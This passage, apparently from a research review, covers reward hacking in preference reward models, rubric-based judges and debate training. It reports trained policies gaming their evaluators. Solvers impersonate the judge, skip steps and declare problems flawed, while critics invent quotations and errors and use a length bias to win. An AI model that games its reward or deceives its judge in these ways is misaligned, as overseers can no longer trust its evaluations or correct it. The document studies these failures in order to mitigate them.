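Developers can also retrain reward models on known exploits, much as Zhao and colleagues hardened their judges. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a policy to write a counsellor's replies to patients, using a reward model that had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising during training, but the policy's score on a separate counselling benchmark rose and then fell. Summary quality followed a similar pattern when OpenAI optimized against a frozen reward model. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start.

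The researchers collected the habits that the reward model seemed to encourage and made about 15,000 new training pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply showed none of these habits and had scored well under the old reward model, while the rejected reply to the same patient showed at least one. They added the pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples, retrained the reward model and trained a policy against it.

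The benchmark score rose and fell again, but this time the policy developed mostly different habits. A static test would not have revealed the problem, because the old and new reward models predicted preferences almost equally well (78.48% and 78.61% accuracy). The benchmark measures counselling quality, so the experiment is evidence about reward hacking in general and doesn't give a false acceptance rate.

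Fixing a bias can also create the opposite one. Reward models have often favoured long answers, and some developers have selected their training data to remove this preference. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using wrong answers of about 184 words and correct answers that were either about as long or stretched to about 477 words. An older model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones had overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Training a policy against such a model would encourage short answers, even when they are wrong.

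When an answer was wrong, all five models also preferred a flat statement to one that began by admitting uncertainty. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and uncertainty by removing a signal corresponding to each bias from the models' internal calculations, without much loss of accuracy elsewhere. The method worked poorly for flattery and for preferences between the writing styles of different language models. These biases seem to be linked to other things the reward model has learned, so they are hard to remove separately.

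### Adding criteria to a judge's list

When a judge works from a rubric, or list of criteria, developers can close a loophole by adding a criterion. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a system that does this automatically. One model looks for a poor answer that outscores an honest one, the system adds criteria to stop it, and the first model tries again against the new list.

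After the first repair, the attacker found another exploit in 247 of 293 cases, and the system repaired the list again. The honest answer scored higher than the exploit on 0.1% of the tasks before any repairs and on 33% afterwards, which still leaves most of the tasks unsolved. Searching deliberately for exploits is a harsher test than ordinary training, which can reinforce only the exploits that the policy happens to produce.

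An added rule may also disguise an exploit without removing it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports this in simulations of real-world regulations, including rules on drug patents and credit cards. Repeated repairs led to outputs that seemed more compliant but often relied on the same trick. Many repairs targeted the wording of the exploit instead of the reason it worked. More generally, penalizing what a monitor can see may teach a model to hide misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

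Policies don't always need to find new loopholes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the kinds of error judges made stayed almost the same throughout training. Judges gave full credit for meeting only part of a criterion, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of the mistaken credit, whether the judge was weak or strong. Nobody had closed these loopholes during training, so the policy could keep using them.

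The same study shows why a better judge can't make up for a poor rubric. Even when the policy was trained with the stronger judge, a panel of leading models applying the rubric preferred its medical answers to the original model's 85.8% of the time, but without the rubric the panel preferred the original model's answers 78.4% of the time. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little was for avoiding mistakes. The trained policy's answers became more complete but also longer and less accurate.

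### Changing the target during training

Some researchers change the reward during training because a policy has time to find the weaknesses of a fixed evaluator. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the policy can't rely on a template that satisfies the same list every time. This makes a fixed list harder to exploit, but it doesn't add criteria that the list is missing.

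In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead train one model to search for a reward model's weaknesses and another to use the reward model's internal activity to recognize the exploits the first one finds. They report that a detector trained on one kind of task also helped suppress exploits on others. If that holds more widely, a developer wouldn't need to discover every exploit separately.

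Baldo and colleagues kept their original reward model but added penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model read 32 of the policy's recent replies and looked for habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. It could add one penalty at a time, and a judge then checked every new reply for the listed habits. The training reward was:

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalized habits in the reply

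Over 200 steps, the system found 20 habits in the counselling task. Some disappeared soon after it began to penalize them, and it then dropped the penalties. The most common habits became rarer but never went away. The policy finished with a benchmark score of 3.80, compared with 3.37 for a policy trained on the reward model alone. That other policy's best score at any point was 3.69, so stopping its training early would not have closed the whole gap.

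The penalties also helped with the retrained reward model, so the two repairs can be combined. But the language model that writes the penalties can respond only to habits that have already appeared in several replies and that it identifies as faults. It could detect that too many replies begin with "Okay" much more easily than a plausible clinical error that the reward model also misses.

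## Training a critic together with the model it criticizes

Developers who block loopholes one at a time fall behind because the policy keeps changing. Debate training is meant to prevent this by training a critic against the policy's newest answers. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018, hoping that a weak judge could supervise strong models if the models exposed each other's mistakes. In an experiment that Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026, the judge stayed accurate for much longer with a critic than without one, and the policy solved slightly more problems. But the critic learned to exploit the judge when critiques could be long or the judge was very weak.

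### How the game works

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both the solver and the critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that didn't change during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

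Each round had four steps:

1. The solver reasoned privately, then wrote a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic read the solution, reasoned privately and wrote a short critique. The word limit was 50, 100 or 150, depending on the run.
3. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest.

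If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Apart from penalties for breaking the format or word limit, the two rewards always added up to one, so one role could gain only if the other lost. A solver that found a trick would lose its advantage once the critic learned to expose the trick. But a critic that truthfully confirmed a right answer would usually get almost no reward.

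To train both roles, the software chose one turn at random, had the policy write several versions of it, and continued from each version until there was a verdict. It then reinforced the versions that received higher rewards. About half of the training therefore went to solving and half to criticizing.

The researchers compared this with training on the judge's verdicts without a critic. They also trained a policy with the answer key as the reward, to estimate what a nearly perfect evaluator would achieve. In the other runs, they used the key only to measure progress.

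They tracked the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relationship to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct acceptances, FN false rejections, FP false acceptances and TN correct rejections. Of the three invented raters in the first section, the lenient one has an MCC of 0.45, the strict one 0.46 and the sharp one 0.71. A judge that only became stricter would therefore raise its MCC very little.

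### The judge with and without a critic

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's MCC declined steadily as the solver learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. The solver adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. It also inserted comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

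With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak. The solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but late in training it no longer impersonated anyone. These are the highest accuracies each kind of training reached on problems not used for training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
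| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Two percentage points is a small gain, but comparing peaks probably understates the practical benefit, because the researchers needed the answer key to find the peak of the run without a critic. A developer with no key wouldn't know when to stop and could easily train past that peak.

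The results combine three runs without a critic and four with a critic, but only one run used the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

The solver also learned more slowly in the debate runs, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the game stable and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Slower training alone could have delayed the exploitation of the judge, but it is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak or the absence of impersonation.

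A related experiment suggests why these exploits can spread so widely. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, policies trained with the answer key did much worse on new problems, while those trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of their reward. Kenton and colleagues think that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach a policy to fool it on many others.

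### What the critic learned

Early in training, the critic often conceded that the solver was right. By late in training it rarely did, because the reward had overridden its usual instructions to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It behaved the same way when a different prompt told it to argue against the solver as strongly as possible.

The critic learned to make some useful criticisms, pointing out steps the solver had skipped and claims it hadn't justified, and these convinced the judge. It also learned to nitpick the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex, which won a few votes but rarely a majority.

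The word limits were essential. In preliminary experiments without them, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. If the judge rejects nearly everything, right answers get little more reward than wrong ones, so the solver can learn little. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. But a limit of 150 words can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

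A critic can also detect a wrong answer without being able to convince the judge. The researchers tested this by giving critics the answer key and training them against a fixed solver. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge's votes may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or the judge may have tended to keep its first verdict.

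Training could override both good and bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it obeyed at first. It once wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After enough training, it solved problems about as well as a solver with normal instructions. This was a mild test, because a model can abandon an instruction more easily than a habit it learned in earlier training.

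### A weaker judge and a third turn

The team then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, they compared training without a critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a rebuttal from the solver. The judge's MCC held up best with the rebuttal and worst without a critic, and the solver's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critic. Adding the rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge.

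Less encouragingly, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solver, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and used bold text and capital letters for emphasis. Without a rebuttal, the judge was easily swayed. In the rebuttal, the solver also used capitals and accused the critic of misconduct, but the exchange still seems to have brought the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

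The solver can improve even when the critic behaves badly. In another run with the weakened judge, the team told both roles to mislead it. The solver stopped following these instructions, but the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors. The judge was less accurate than with normal instructions, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same.

### Changes that didn't help

Several simpler changes to the training failed to stop the solver from exploiting the judge:

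- **Frozen critics.** In preliminary runs, an existing model that didn't train with the solver wrote the critiques. The results were similar to or worse than those without a critic.
- **Draws.** Letting a debate end in a draw did no better.
- **Pairwise comparison.** The judge chose the better of two solutions, on the theory that a right answer would make a wrong one easier to spot. The policy exploited the judge faster than before, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.
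- **Step-by-step solutions.** The solver had to write short, numbered steps so that the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with the solver's reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues conclude from the results with frozen critics that the critic must train alongside the solver. That is plausible, because a frozen critic can't learn to recognize new tricks. But they also cite an experiment that imitated training by selecting the best of several attempts. In that experiment, a critic improved accuracy, and optimizing the critic added little. Selection is much weaker than training, though, and a frozen critic may be enough until the solver finds a trick the critic can't recognize. Neither result shows how much the critic's own training contributes.

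### A critic that won by being harsh

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time, with a smaller open model as the solver and critic and an even smaller one as the judge. Kenton and colleagues discuss this work because the game was similar but the judge did worse. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to denounce solutions in strong language whether or not they were wrong. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers.

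Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the easier problems that Wells and colleagues used. On these problems, the policy and a stronger version of the judge were already close to their limits. To leave room for improvement, Wells and colleagues restricted how long the policy could reason. A policy close to its limit has little left to learn about finding real errors, so it may gain more by becoming persuasive.

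Differences in the rules probably mattered too. Each critique could run to 768 tokens (very roughly 575 words), whereas Kenton and colleagues allowed at most 150 words. The judge was also very weak. When Kenton and colleagues removed the word limit or weakened their own judge, their critic behaved in much the same way. Having the last word may have helped the critic but can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also had it in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment.

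The solver could still improve because the harsh critic mainly caused false rejections. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic reduces these rates to 50% and 10%. The gap between the rates falls from 50 points to 40, so training would still favour right answers. If the critic became so persuasive that the rates fell to 2% and 1%, the gap would be only 1 point.

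The two experiments are consistent on whether debate can improve a solver, but they differ on what happened to the judge, and neither shows that the critic became honest. The experiment by Wells and colleagues is smaller, and its results come from a single random seed.

### When a judge can use a critique

A critic can help only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge uses it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without any training, using five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair wrote and defended an answer, and the weaker one judged it. In the debates, a critic based on the stronger model agreed or disagreed with the answer. The paper compared these debates with a form of consultancy in which the stronger model argued for its own answer and there was no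 critic, so no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

In three pairs, the critic reduced false acceptance by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points with little change in false rejection, so the judges became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two pairs, the critic made no clear difference to the judge's overall performance.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated these groups. In the successful pairs, the critic classified answers better than the unaided judge did, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critique was present. One of these judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts on consultancies but in only 16% to 31% of those on debates, where it treated the critique as testimony to summarize.

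The conditions are sensible, but five pairs can't establish them as a rule. The two conditions always occurred together, and the successful pairs were also the most capable ones. A developer could still measure both conditions before using debate, as Elasky and colleagues recommend. Those measurements might change during training, because a critic trained with the solver could gain or lose its advantage over the judge.

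The critic in this experiment received no reward. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account of the work, describes the debates as non-adversarial because the critic was free to agree. The critic mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, so judges who followed it seldom rejected right answers because of invented flaws. Training a critic to win gives it an incentive to invent flaws. That difference in incentives probably explains much of the gap between these results and those of Wells and colleagues.

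Rebuttals added nothing to the judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from a rebuttal with their normal judge. An older experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that judges who heard from two consultants, neither of whom could see the other's arguments, did almost as well as judges of real debates. Most of the benefit seems to come from hearing a case for each side, unless the judge is too weak to assess the two cases without help.

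That experiment also compared training for debate with training for consultancy. The models argued for assigned answers to reading questions. Judges became 4 percentage points more accurate as debaters learned to win, but no more accurate as consultants did. Having a persuasive opponent thus seems to affect whether persuasion training helps the judge, although these models were learning to argue, not to find answers.

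### Debate with human judges

If debate worked only with model judges, it couldn't directly improve human feedback. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 people. The participants saw pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. They chose between the two statements before and after the arguments.

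In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancies, a single copy defended one statement, true or false, and the participant could ask it questions.

| What people saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and the small decline after consultancy was not. People had to choose one statement from each pair, so they couldn't have improved just by becoming stricter. But the people who saw debates started well below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply a group of about 92, so the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, a range that includes 50%. The gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. The experiment is fairly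 good evidence that debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that it produced reliable judges.

People's confidence after the arguments gave some indication of whether they were right. In a combined sample that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with at least 75% confidence. A developer could therefore use only the confident verdicts, but this would mean discarding many verdicts.

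Results varied among model judges. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this fall could be chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew many of these facts already, which may partly explain why their results differed from people's.

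These tests used fixed debates, and no one trained a policy on the verdicts. A debater trained on people's approval might learn tactics that sway people as long critiques swayed the model judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) gives some reason for concern, because human judges usually chose the side whose argument included a bias, such as excessive length.

Noticing the bias didn't seem to protect the judges. Those whose written explanations alluded to it chose the biased side 62% of the time (8 of 13), about the same as judges who noticed nothing (64%). Those who identified a flaw in the reasoning chose the biased side 47% of the time (9 of 19). The groups are very small, but the pattern resembles the results of general warnings, where having doubts without finding a specific error often changed little.

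### Juries and shared mistakes

A critic trained for long enough may find any mistake that a judge makes consistently. In a 2026 paper that Carro and colleagues discuss, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that such errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a jury of different judges might reduce the risk. They consider recursive debates, in which the debaters break a complex problem into simpler subproblems, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) explains. A judge who is right about most subproblems could still be unsafe if a debater can steer the argument towards one that the judge gets wrong.

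Juries help when their members make different mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best single judge scored 89.55%, and the best jury of three scored 89.61%. If three judges that accurate made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. But the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes, so voting could correct almost none of them. Having the judges debate one another also failed to beat the best member judging alone.

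Carro and colleagues similarly found that juries of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than juries of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member juries of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered it for juries made up of copies of one model. In the single-model juries, members in the minority often gave way to the majority, and they abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Requiring a unanimous decision lowered accuracy. The mixed juries also had different instructions about their members' backgrounds, so using different models may not be the only reason they did better.

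Carro and colleagues found that human juries also judged more accurately after a debate, and that discussing the debate afterwards brought no further improvement. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it when people's verdicts were combined by majority vote, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when confident people's verdicts were given more weight.

The method of combining verdicts matters most when a few judges are badly wrong. *RoPoLL* proves that under the usual polling method, a single corrupted judge can distort a jury's score without limit, and it proposes an alternative that tolerates corruption in up to half the jury. That would help if a debater had learned to fool one unusual judge, but not if most of the jury had the same weakness, such as the preference for long arguments that Kenton and colleagues' critic exploited. None of these jury experiments trained a debater against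 the jury, so they don't show whether a debater trained that way would find a weakness that most members share.
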